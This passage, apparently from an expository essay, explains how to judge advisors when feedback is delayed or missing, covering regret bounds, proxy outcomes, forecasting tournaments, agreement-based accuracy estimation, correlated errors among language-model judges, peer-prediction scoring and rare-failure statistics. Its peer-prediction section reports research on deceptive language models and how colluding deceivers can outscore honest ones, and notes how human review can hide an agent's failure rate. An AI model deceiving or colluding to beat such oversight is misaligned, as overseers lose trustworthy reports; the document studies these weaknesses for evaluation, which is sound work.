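The last bound is higher than 10,000, the number of requests, so it guarantees nothing. Over a million requests with the same delay, the bound is about 137,000, or 13.7% of them.

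The learner needs to know an upper limit on D in advance to set η. Levy and colleagues say that if it doesn't, it can start with a guess and double it whenever D turns out to be larger.

### How much of the cost is unavoidable

Levy and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the delay term by more than a constant factor. For the proof, they group the rounds into blocks and deliver all of a block's outcomes at its end, so the learner must make every decision in the block without them. Each block then works like a single round with a very large loss.

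Suppose, for example, that there are two departments and ten blocks of 1,000 requests. For each advisor and each block, a fair coin decides whether he is right on all 1,000 requests or wrong on all of them. On average, the learner misroutes 5,000 requests whatever it does, while the luckiest of the eight advisors misroutes about 2,790, so the regret is about 2,210. The regret is the same even if the learner eventually sees every department's result. Without delay, Hedge's regret under full feedback is at most 102.

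Ryabchenko and colleagues trace the standard solution for a fixed delay to Weinberger and Ordentlich, who in 2002 split the rounds among separate learners. With a delay of 1,000, the desk would run 1,001 copies of Hedge and give each one every 1,001st request. Each copy gets the result of its last request before its next one, but it handles only about ten requests. With full feedback, the desk's regret is at most about 3,230, so the best possible guarantee for this delay lies between 2,210 and 3,230.

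A few very late outcomes need not do much harm. Suppose 50 requests take 5,000 rounds each and all the others return their results at once. The total delay D is 250,000, and its square root is 500, but a learner that ignores those 50 results loses at most 50 points because of them. Ryabchenko and colleagues use this kind of skipping in a method that can adapt many algorithms designed for immediate feedback to tolerate delay. The method doesn't need to know the delays in advance, but it works best with algorithms that change their choices slowly.

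Hedge and EXP4 do change slowly. Without this property, a learner can fail when feedback is delayed by a single round. Levy and colleagues prove this for a learner that relies on a prediction model instead of a fixed list of advisors. In their example, every request is of a new kind, and each round's model is exactly right about the current request but makes random predictions about all others. With immediate feedback, the learner would make no mistakes. With a delay of one round, it has only earlier versions of the model, whose predictions about the current request are random, so it is wrong half the time.

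### When the advisors' skill does not change

The bounds above hold even if an opponent changes the losses during the run. Delay does much less harm if each advisor has a fixed error rate. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues (2025) show in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* that the harm then depends on the largest number of outcomes missing at any one time, not on the length of the run.

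In the example with one advisor who loses 0.2 per round and seven who lose 0.4, the learner can only choose among them evenly until the first result arrives. This loses 0.175 more per round than following the best advisor, or 175 points over 1,000 rounds. After that, one result arrives per round, and the learner can drop the weaker advisors as soon as the evidence is clear. The delay therefore still adds only about 175 points of loss if the run lasts a million rounds. Against an opponent, a run that long would increase the delay term √D from about 3,200 to about 32,000.

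A learner that doesn't know which case it is in can use Schlisselberg and colleagues' algorithm, which starts by assuming that error rates are fixed. It treats each advisor as an action, tries them equally often, and drops any that are clearly worse than another. It still follows a dropped advisor occasionally, in case he has improved. It halves the probability of following him if his results stay as poor as before, and doubles that probability if they look much better. Chance alone will make some dropped advisors look better, so the algorithm concludes that error rates are changing only after about 28 such apparent improvements in a run of 10,000 rounds. It then switches to a method designed to work against an opponent. Its regret is within logarithmic factors of the best possible in both cases.

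None of this helps if the delay is longer than the whole series of decisions. Someone who chooses a pension planner every year for thirty years, and learns the first result only after the last choice, makes every choice without feedback.

### Scoring advisors on early signals

One way to shorten the wait is to score advisors on a proxy, an early signal that predicts the final outcome. A company that lets AI coding assistants design its software may need a year to find out which designs are expensive to maintain, but it can see within a week whether a design passes its tests.

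Suppose the company's old records show that 10% of the designs that passed their tests needed expensive repairs within a year, against 60% of those that failed. Assistant A's designs pass 90% of the time and assistant B's pass 80% of the time. The company can then estimate how many of each assistant's designs will need repairs:

- A: 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%
- B: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%

This calculation relies on a condition that statisticians call surrogacy. The long-run outcome must depend on the advice only through the proxy, or in symbols

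P(outcome | proxy, advice) = P(outcome | proxy).

Among designs that passed, for example, it must make no difference to the repair rate which assistant wrote them.

The condition fails if the advice affects the outcome in a way the proxy misses. If A passes tests by adding special cases that make the code harder to change, perhaps 25% of its passing designs will need repairs. A's true rate is then 28.5%, and B is the better assistant. Choosing advisors by a proxy also gives them a reason to improve the proxy rather than the outcome, as with the agent who repaired cameras just well enough to pass the dealer's test.

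After a heart attack, for example, irregular heartbeats are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppressed them. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, around 1990, two of these drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but more than twice as many patients died on them as on a placebo.

The calculation also assumes that the old link between proxy and outcome still holds. That assumption matters less if the company only wants to rank the assistants. If 30% of all passing designs now needed repairs, whichever assistant wrote them, the estimates would rise to 33% and 36%, and A would still rank first.

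After a year, the company can test the condition by comparing the repair rates of A's and B's passing designs. By then it will probably be using newer assistants, and the test provides little evidence about them.

Rankings of AI forecasters already use an early signal of this kind. ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with human forecasters, adds a new system to its main leaderboard only after 50 days. A preliminary leaderboard ranks it sooner, on questions that already have answers. In July 2026, 17 entries on the preliminary leaderboard ranked above the superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of short-run predictions), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

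### Short-run accuracy and long-run judgement

Forecasts about the distant future are the hardest case. If one forecaster puts the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 1% and another at 10%, perhaps nobody alive today will learn which was closer. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a field with slow feedback and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". The obvious proxy is accuracy on questions that resolve sooner.

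The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, gives the best evidence so far on whether this proxy helps. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, and by 2025 the answers to 38 were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results.

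Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, with a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups that was not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, always predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

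Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to the result that actually occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
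| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The similar overall scores therefore hide differences between subjects. Someone who needs advice about AI would do better to compare the groups on the AI questions alone, although there are only a few.

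The institute then compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accurate forecasters were about as worried about the long run as inaccurate ones, so giving them extra weight would hardly change the group's estimate of the risks.

The lack of correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and the size of their long-run risk estimates does not show that short-run accuracy is useless for judging long-run forecasts, because nobody can yet measure how accurate those estimates are. If short-run skill carried over and the weaker forecasters mostly exaggerated the risks, the better forecasters would have given lower estimates, and the correlation would not be zero. But it could be zero if skill carried over and the weaker forecasters erred equally in both directions. It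 would also be zero if skill did not carry over.

The measure of short-run skill is also noisy. Suppose two people forecast 38 events that each have a 50% chance of happening. One is typically off by 10 percentage points and the other by 20, in random directions. The worse forecaster gets the better squared-error score, the usual measure, about one time in five. With 100 questions this happens about one time in eleven, but a large tournament has many mediocre forecasters who might get lucky. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) concludes from simulations that even 100 questions are too few to identify the most accurate forecasters reliably. This noise pushes correlations towards zero even if the true link is strong.

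### Does a track record carry over?

Even a perfect measure of short-run skill might not predict long-run skill. Professional economic forecasters are fairly accurate about the near term but overconfident about the next year or two, according to New York Fed research described in Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024). They seem to underestimate how much conditions can change, a mistake that matters little over a few months.

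An advisor's track record in one subject may not carry over to another either. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that some people earned their reputation for predicting AI by extending technical trends, a method that works badly for politics and culture. Nardo's example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier set of predictions whose technical claims mostly held up while most of the political and cultural ones did not. If politics now has more influence on how AI develops, a record built on technical predictions is a worse guide to who will be right next.

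Forecasting errors about AI have at least been consistent. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed the 18 months to October 2026 and found that superforecasters had again underestimated progress more than AI experts had, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Alexander (2026) recalls in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Todd cites an AI solution to one of them that OpenAI published in September. A learner can correct for errors that keep the same direction, but a correction learned from benchmark scores may not apply to estimates of catastrophe.

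*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, but describes using those track records to judge long-range forecasts as an open problem. The next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists; superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The 2030 results will show whether people who were accurate over three years were also accurate over eight. Until the questions about 2100 resolve, the only direct way to compare forecasters on them is by how much they agree with one another.

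## Estimating reliability from agreement when no outcomes arrive

If outcomes never arrive, a learner can only compare the advisors' answers with one another. When three advisors answer the same yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently, the learner can work out how accurate each one is from how often each pair agrees.

### Three advisors and no answer key

Suppose a museum asks three scholars whether a certain master painted each of many unsigned portraits. Scholars 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the portraits, scholars 1 and 3 on 66%, and scholars 2 and 3 on 62%.

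The calculation needs two assumptions. The scholars' errors must be independent given the truth, so one scholar's mistake about a portrait doesn't make another's more likely. Each scholar must also err equally often on genuine portraits and on the rest. If two scholars have accuracies a and b, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives an expression that factorises:

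2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

If an advisor is right with probability a, then 2a − 1 measures their skill, which is 0 for someone who tosses a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. The rate at which two advisors agree gives the product of their skills.

| Scholars | Agreement | Product of their skills |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 66% | 0.32 |
| 2 and 3 | 62% | 0.24 |

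Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of scholar 1's skill, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Scholar 1's skill is therefore 0.8, which means being right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for scholar 2 and 70% for scholar 3. Two scholars would not be enough, because they would agree 74% of the time whether their accuracies were 90% and 80% or both about 85%.

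The estimates are noisier when the correct answers are unknown. With 1,000 portraits, the standard error for scholar 1 is about 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 0.9 if the museum knew the answers, so the museum needs about seven times as many portraits for the same precision. The method fails when the other two advisors are barely better than chance. If both are right 55% of the time, they agree on 50.5% of questions, and the formula divides by a number that is almost entirely noise.

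### Dawid and Skene's model

The second assumption is often false. If one portrait in ten is genuine, a scholar who always answers "not genuine" is right 90% of the time without knowing anything about portraits. Two such scholars always agree, so the formula gives both a perfect score.

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a model that drops this assumption and allows any number of possible answers. It gives each advisor a table with the probability of every answer for every possible truth, so an advisor who always answers "not genuine" has the same probabilities whatever the truth is. The model also has a number for how common each truth is. It keeps the assumption that errors are independent given the truth. The usual way to fit it is a procedure called expectation–maximisation:

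1. Take the majority's answer to each question as the truth.
2. Work out each advisor's table, and how common each truth is, as if these answers were correct.
3. For each question, give every possible truth a probability proportional to how common it is, times the probability that each advisor would then have answered as he did.
4. Return to step 2, using these probabilities instead of the majority's answers, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

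Suppose half of the museum's portraits are genuine. Scoring the scholars against the majority gives them 89%, 85% and 77%. This overstates the accuracy of the two weaker scholars, because each one's own vote counts toward the majority he is scored against. The next round of estimation gives 88%, 82% and 72%, and further rounds approach the true 90%, 80% and 70%. The fitted tables can also be used to weigh the advice. If scholar 1 calls a portrait genuine and the other two disagree, the probability that it is genuine is 49%, so his judgment counts for almost as much as theirs combined.

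### Mirror images and copies

Agreement rates cannot distinguish a good pool of advisors from one with every advisor's accuracy reversed. Accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% produce exactly the same agreement rates as 10%, 20% and 30%, because reversing the sign of every skill leaves the products of the skills unchanged. Starting from the majority's answers usually leads the procedure to the solution in which most advisors are better than chance. This assumes that most advisors really are better than chance, which is false on questions where most people share a misconception. Checking scholar 1's answers on three portraits would be enough to choose between the two solutions with 97% confidence.

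Copying causes larger errors. Suppose scholar 3 simply repeats scholar 2, who is right 70% of the time, while scholar 1 is still right 90% of the time. Scholars 2 and 3 now agree on everything, and each agrees with scholar 1 on 66% of the portraits. The three products are 0.32, 0.32 and 1. The formula gives scholars 2 and 3 a skill of 1, which means perfect accuracy, and estimates scholar 1's accuracy at 66%. A museum that trusted these estimates would follow scholars 2 and 3 and be right 70% of the time instead of 90%.

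Three advisors are too few to reveal the problem, because for yes-or-no questions the model has seven unknown numbers and the data supply exactly seven. A fourth advisor adds a check. In the symmetric version, take the product of skills for scholars 1 and 2, estimated from their agreement, and multiply it by the same estimate for scholars 3 and 4. If the model holds, the other two ways of pairing the scholars must give the same result. If the fourth scholar is independent and right 80% of the time, the pairing that puts the copies together gives 0.48, while the other two each give 0.077.

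Even this check fails if all the advisors depend on one source. Suppose every scholar relies on an old catalogue that is right about 70% of the portraits, and they remember its verdicts correctly 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Their agreement rates are again 74%, 66% and 62%, and the method again gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. But these figures measure how well the scholars remember the catalogue. The scholars are right about the portraits only 66%, 62% and 58% of the time, and no amount of agreement data would reveal the difference.

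Errors can also coincide without a common source, because some questions are hard. If every scholar is right about the easy half of the portraits and about 60% of the hard half, each scholar's accuracy is 80%, but the formula gives 86%.

### How many errors AI models share

AI advisors are an obvious use for these methods, since a learner can easily ask many models the same question. However, the models are trained on similar data, and several studies have measured how much their errors overlap.

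Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would match a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against about 13% for random errors. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for company, architecture and size. One pair from two different companies, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

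The same paper tested using one model as a judge, with its answers as the answer key for the others. Shared mistakes then counted as correct, so each judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted shared errors into a number of independent votes. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, the formula is

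effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate logically, and 100 people had labelled each pair. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, a hundred judges would be equivalent to only 2.5. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% expected from independent judges with the same error rates. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time.

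Dawid and Skene's method and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when Kohli gave them the correct labels. Shared difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the gap on this dataset, depending on how finely Kohli grouped the items. The correct label is the one most of the 100 people chose, and a third of the items came from those that divided people most, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings. The nine models are no longer current, but Kim and colleagues found that better models share more errors, so there is little reason to expect newer models to be more independent.

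Asking one model repeatedly is an extreme case of copying. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, with 50 attempts at each question. On the science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts for 77% of the entries, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 questions. When GPT-4.1 and the mid-sized Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 10 times out of 14 (71%), against 38% expected by chance. For the smallest Claude model, the figure was 10 out of 15 (67%), against 31% expected by chance. For the largest, it was 6 out of 12 (50%), which was not statistically significant. These samples are small, and a few of the questions may have wrong answer keys.

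Agreement could still save effort. Ding found that a rule to stop asking once the answers settled would have used 60% fewer attempts without increasing errors.

Counting correlated votes as independent should also make the fitted probabilities too extreme. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, found that Dawid and Skene's method was overconfident across 39 human-labelled datasets, while using the vote share as a probability was underconfident. On one set of labels from language models, the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 8.9 percentage points for Dawid and Skene's method and 1.5 for the vote share. They prove that the ideal version of the method is perfectly calibrated if its model of the advisors is correct, so the overconfidence suggests that the model's assumptions do not hold.

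### Paying advisors to make one another predictable

So far the advisors have had no stake in the result, but if the museum starts paying scholars according to agreement, they have a reason to change their answers. Suppose one portrait in ten is genuine and two scholars are each right 80% of the time. A scholar who thinks a portrait is genuine should still expect the other to answer "not genuine" 62% of the time, because genuine portraits are rare. If the fee rewards matching answers, he does best to answer "not genuine" despite his opinion.

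Peer prediction is a family of payment rules designed to remove this incentive. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, trace it to a 2005 paper by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser. The original version required the organiser to know in advance how the advisors' opinions were correlated, and later versions estimate this from many questions. The rule pays an advisor for making another advisor's answer easier to predict:

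score = log P(other's answer, given this advisor's answer) − log P(other's answer).

The second term removes the reward for agreeing with what everyone expected. In the example, the scholar who thinks the portrait is genuine expects to score about +0.037 if he says so and −0.036 if he answers "not genuine". Honesty now gives him a higher expected score, although his answer will probably differ from the other scholar's.

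In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) get the probabilities from a separate language model. They call it the expert, but "predictor" is a better name here. It estimates how likely one advisor's answer is, first without seeing another advisor's answer and then after seeing it. Each advisor takes a turn as the one whose answer is predicted and as the one whose answer is shown to the predictor. The predictor has its own score, which is highest when it reports its true probabilities.

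Their first theorem, adapted from earlier work, assumes that all the advisors and predictors share the same beliefs about how everybody's private opinions are related. Honest reporting by everyone is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by deviating alone. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher score, but some may give the same scores. If all the advisors reversed their answers and the predictor knew it, the scores would not change, so the mirror-image problem remains.

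Shared beliefs are unrealistic, as Qiu and colleagues say, so their second theorem allows beliefs to differ, provided that they all come from the same distribution and the differences are bounded. Honesty is then an approximate equilibrium if there are enough advisors and predictors. With modest differences in belief, four possible answers and a 95% guarantee that nobody can gain more than 0.1 by deviating from honesty, their formula requires about 1,500 advisors and 1,500 predictors. That possible gain is still larger than the advantage of honesty in the portrait example, which is 0.073.

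### What the experiments found

The experiments used far smaller pools. In one, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then had four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, answer questions from 85 subjects, and scored the answers by peer prediction. Training the damaged model to prefer the high-scoring answers restored most of the lost accuracy. The model making the predictions had only 135 million parameters, yet this method worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model rate the answers directly.

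Small predictors generally worked better when the advisors were much more capable. Models that rated answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked against models 100 times the predictor's size. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak predictor cannot work out the answer itself, so an honest advisor's answer helps it a lot and a misleading one clearly harms its predictions.

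The scores were much less reliable on single questions. In tests of honest against deceptive versions of the same model, the honest version scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. The correlation between average score and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, wrong answers scored slightly higher overall than right ones. A learner would therefore need some questions with known answers to choose a predictor that works for its subject, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

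### When advisors coordinate on something else

The equilibrium theorems cover only an advisor who deviates alone. Under the same rule, several advisors who deviate together can score much higher than honest ones. In the portrait example, two honest scholars earn an average score of about 0.014. If both instead repeat a catalogue that calls 26% of the portraits genuine, and the predictor has learned to expect this, their average score is 0.57, about forty times as high. The score is high because each answer completely reveals the other, so it doesn't depend on whether the catalogue is right about any portrait.

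Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four advisors with one, two or three deceivers. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, a lone deceiver scored below the honest advisors, but when there were two or three, the deceivers scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter predictor, the honest advisors still scored higher when there were two deceivers, but the results were mixed when there were three. The researchers describe guarantees against collusion as an open problem.

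Zhang and colleagues study a common form of coordination, in which people paid to label data paste in a chatbot's answers instead. Their remedy requires the organiser to get the chatbot's answers too. Similarly, the museum would look up each portrait in the catalogue and group the portraits by the catalogue's answer. Within each group, a scholar earns a point for agreeing with a colleague about the same portrait and loses a point if his answer matches the colleague's answer about a different portrait. A scholar who copies the catalogue gives the same answer throughout a group, so his gains and losses cancel and he scores about zero. An honest scholar agrees with colleagues more often about the same portrait than about different ones, so he earns a positive score.

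This method works against people who copy some answers and do the rest honestly, as long as honest answers remain more strongly correlated than copied ones once the organiser has sorted the questions. That condition held on two sets of subjective labels when the organiser and the cheats used the same chatbot. Guarding against every kind of cheating needs a stronger condition, which the researchers' tests suggest usually fails. The organiser must also know which source the advisors share and be able to consult it. That is possible with a chatbot or a catalogue, but not obviously with a misconception that many AI models learned from the same training data.

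### Forecasters who predict forecasters

A related method uses human forecasters who have already proved their skill on other questions. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide such forecasters into two separate groups and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median, so nobody has to wait for the event. If forecasters expect the other group to work hard and report its best estimate, they earn the most by doing the same.

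Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other can also reward low-effort answers. Suppose three forecasters must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three agree. Each can write down 0, look up a quick figure of 100 million, or do serious modelling and reach 500 million. Any of these numbers is an equilibrium, because no forecaster gains by switching alone. The two low-effort equilibria disappear if everybody knows that at least one forecaster always does the modelling, the prize is worth the effort, and everybody expects careful work to lead to the same answer. The last condition is doubtful for the questions where the method would be most useful, such as the risk of extinction, because careful people disagree about them.

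A forecaster may also hold back information that the others are unlikely to have. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. They also suggest keeping the teams anonymous or using more than two teams to guard against collusion.

In a June 2021 test of the method, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win a prize for accuracy, a second for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third only by lottery. The first two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did better than the third. On a stricter measure that also counted how well people judged their own uncertainty, the first group did slightly better than the second.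 So trying to match good forecasters made people about as careful as trying to be right. But the panel was itself competing for accuracy on questions that would soon have answers, so the experiment does not show what happens when two groups predict only each other.

In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues suggested pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal question to give forecasters feedback within days. They call the resulting scores a "silver standard", to be trusted only if using them also improves measurable things such as accuracy on short-run questions. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* raises the possibility that similar measures could identify good forecasters in less than the nine months the original Good Judgment Project took. These measures would select people who are good at predicting what good forecasters think, and it would still be unclear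 whether short-run skill carries over to the long run.

### What a few verified answers add

Verifying a small number of answers can correct much of this problem. In the copying example, agreement rates from thousands of unverified portraits wrongly favored the two copies over scholar 1. Scholar 1 and the copies disagree on 34% of the portraits, and scholar 1 is right in about four-fifths of those cases. If the museum verified nine of the disputed portraits, for example by laboratory tests, there is a 98% probability that scholar 1 would be right about more of them than the copies.

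Verified answers can also correct a cheap judge. Suppose a firm wants to know how many of a language model's 10,000 summaries are faulty. A second model judges all of them and flags 24%. People check a random 100 and find 20 faulty. The judge had flagged 16 of those 20, and also 8 of the 80 sound ones. Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge as the doubly robust estimator corrects its model, by adding the average difference between people and judge on the checked sample to the judge's rate on the whole pool:

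24% + (20% − 24%) = 20%.

The people's sample alone gives 20%, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The combined estimate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, as if people had checked 133 summaries instead of 100. As with the doubly robust estimator, a better judge reduces the noise, and even a poor one causes no bias if the checked summaries are a random sample.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, model the judge's errors directly. Their method has three unknowns: the share of summaries that are faulty (θ), the probability that the judge flags a faulty one (TPR, the true-positive rate), and the probability that it flags a sound one (FPR, the false-positive rate). The judge should then flag a share

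TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ)

of the whole pool. The method, constrained maximum likelihood, chooses the three values that make all the human and judge labels together most probable. It also keeps the two error rates within ranges that the human checks make plausible. In the example, the judge's TPR must lie between about 67% and 87%, and its FPR between about 7% and 15%. Without such limits, an estimate from few human checks can drift to error rates that make no sense.

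The limits are 75% intervals, so the true rate will sometimes lie outside them, which biases the estimate. Shen and colleagues accept this bias in return for less noise. In their tests, the average squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. A version that groups the answers by how confident the judge was had up to about 30% less squared error than the strongest competing method. The gains were largest with few human labels.

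A learner that uses a judge to compare several AI advisors should check some answers from each of them. A judge shares more errors with some advisors than with others, so its error rates measured on one advisor's answers may be wrong for another's. Kim and colleagues give the same advice.

### When expert opinion is the only reference

Some advice can be checked only against other opinions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. There is no known answer to look up, so it compared the models' judgments with the preferences of experienced researchers.

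Ten researchers scored 135 proposals, with four researchers scoring each one, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher only with the two from the other discussion pair, so that discussion between the researchers being compared could not inflate it. Agreement was 53% before the discussions, barely above chance, and 68% among revised judgements in which the researcher felt strongly confident. The final test kept 92 pairs of proposals to which a confident researcher had given clearly different scores, and estimated agreement on these was 77%. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs. Most models were close to chance, and with only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points.

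The 77% measures agreement between people, not accuracy. The formula from the start of this section converts agreement into accuracy if there is a right answer, the researchers are equally good and their errors are independent. An agreement of 77% then corresponds to an accuracy of about 87%. Under the same assumptions, a perfect judge would match the researchers' labels on about 87% of the pairs, and Fable 5's 60% match would correspond to an accuracy of about 64%.

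It is doubtful that the researchers' judgements were independent, because they came from one fellowship programme and one research centre and may share views about what good research looks like. They also had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals before the discussions, or six minutes each. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion. If the researchers all relied on the same first impressions, the test measures how well a model predicts those impressions, and a model with better judgement would lose points where it disagreed with them.

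## What a record without disasters can show

Advisors can agree with one another and have excellent records only because no request has yet exposed their flaws. If a failure is rare and ruinous, the first example the learner sees may be the one that does the damage.

Regret bounds help little here because they grow in proportion to the largest possible loss. If a disaster loses M points, EXP4's bound of 408 at the service desk becomes 408 × M, which allows 408 more disasters than the best advisor would have caused.

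A disaster also ends the process that would have learned from it. If request 4,000 ruins the firm, there are no later requests to route better. Plaut and colleagues point out that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving very well afterwards.

Surviving records are misleading too. Suppose 100 firms follow the same kind of advisor, whose advice ruins a firm once in 5,000 requests on average. After each firm has made up to 10,000 requests, about 14 are left, and none of them has a disaster on record. A newcomer who asks these firms for references will hear only good ones.

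### Counting clean trials

If an advisor's true failure rate is ε, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − ε)^n. The highest rate that a clean record cannot exclude with 95% confidence is the solution of

(1 − ε)^n = 0.05.

For large n this is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate not excluded |
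|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean trials, three times the service desk's whole run. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 47,400. Even after n clean trials, the failure rate could still be high enough to give the next n trials a 95% chance of including a failure.

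*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the formula to a rule that lets an AI agent act alone after ten approved actions without a failure. Ten such actions can't rule out a failure rate of up to 25.9%. They may not measure the agent's reliability at all, because a human reviewer who rejects bad proposals produces a clean run however often the agent makes them. The operator needs to know how often the agent would fail without the reviewer.

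A published failure rate of 0% means little without the number of trials. With 50 trials the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5.8%, and with 50,000 it could be as high as 0.006%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined AI developers' reports and warns that repeated attempts at the same task are not independent trials, so thirty attempts at each of ten tasks should not be counted as 300 trials.

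Clean tests also become weaker evidence as the failure being tested for gets rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a risky model with an acceptable one that fails half as often. The paper calculates how far 520 harmless answers, as many as there are prompts in the widely used AdvBench set of harmful requests, should shift the odds towards the acceptable model.

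| Failure rate of the risky model | Shift in the odds after 520 clean answers |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | × 13.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | × 1.30 |
| 1 in 10,000 | × 1.03 |
| 1 in 100,000 | × 1.003 |

If the risky model's failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 answers without a failure cannot double the odds that an advisor is the safer model. Kaur checked eight test suites and found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

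A tester who tries to provoke a failure can learn much more from each trial. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time against a risky model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One failed attack then shifts the odds by a factor of nine in favor of the acceptable model, about as much as 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure would at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If the attack succeeded 90% of the time against both models, a failed attack would not help tell them apart.

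### Adding what the assessor already believes

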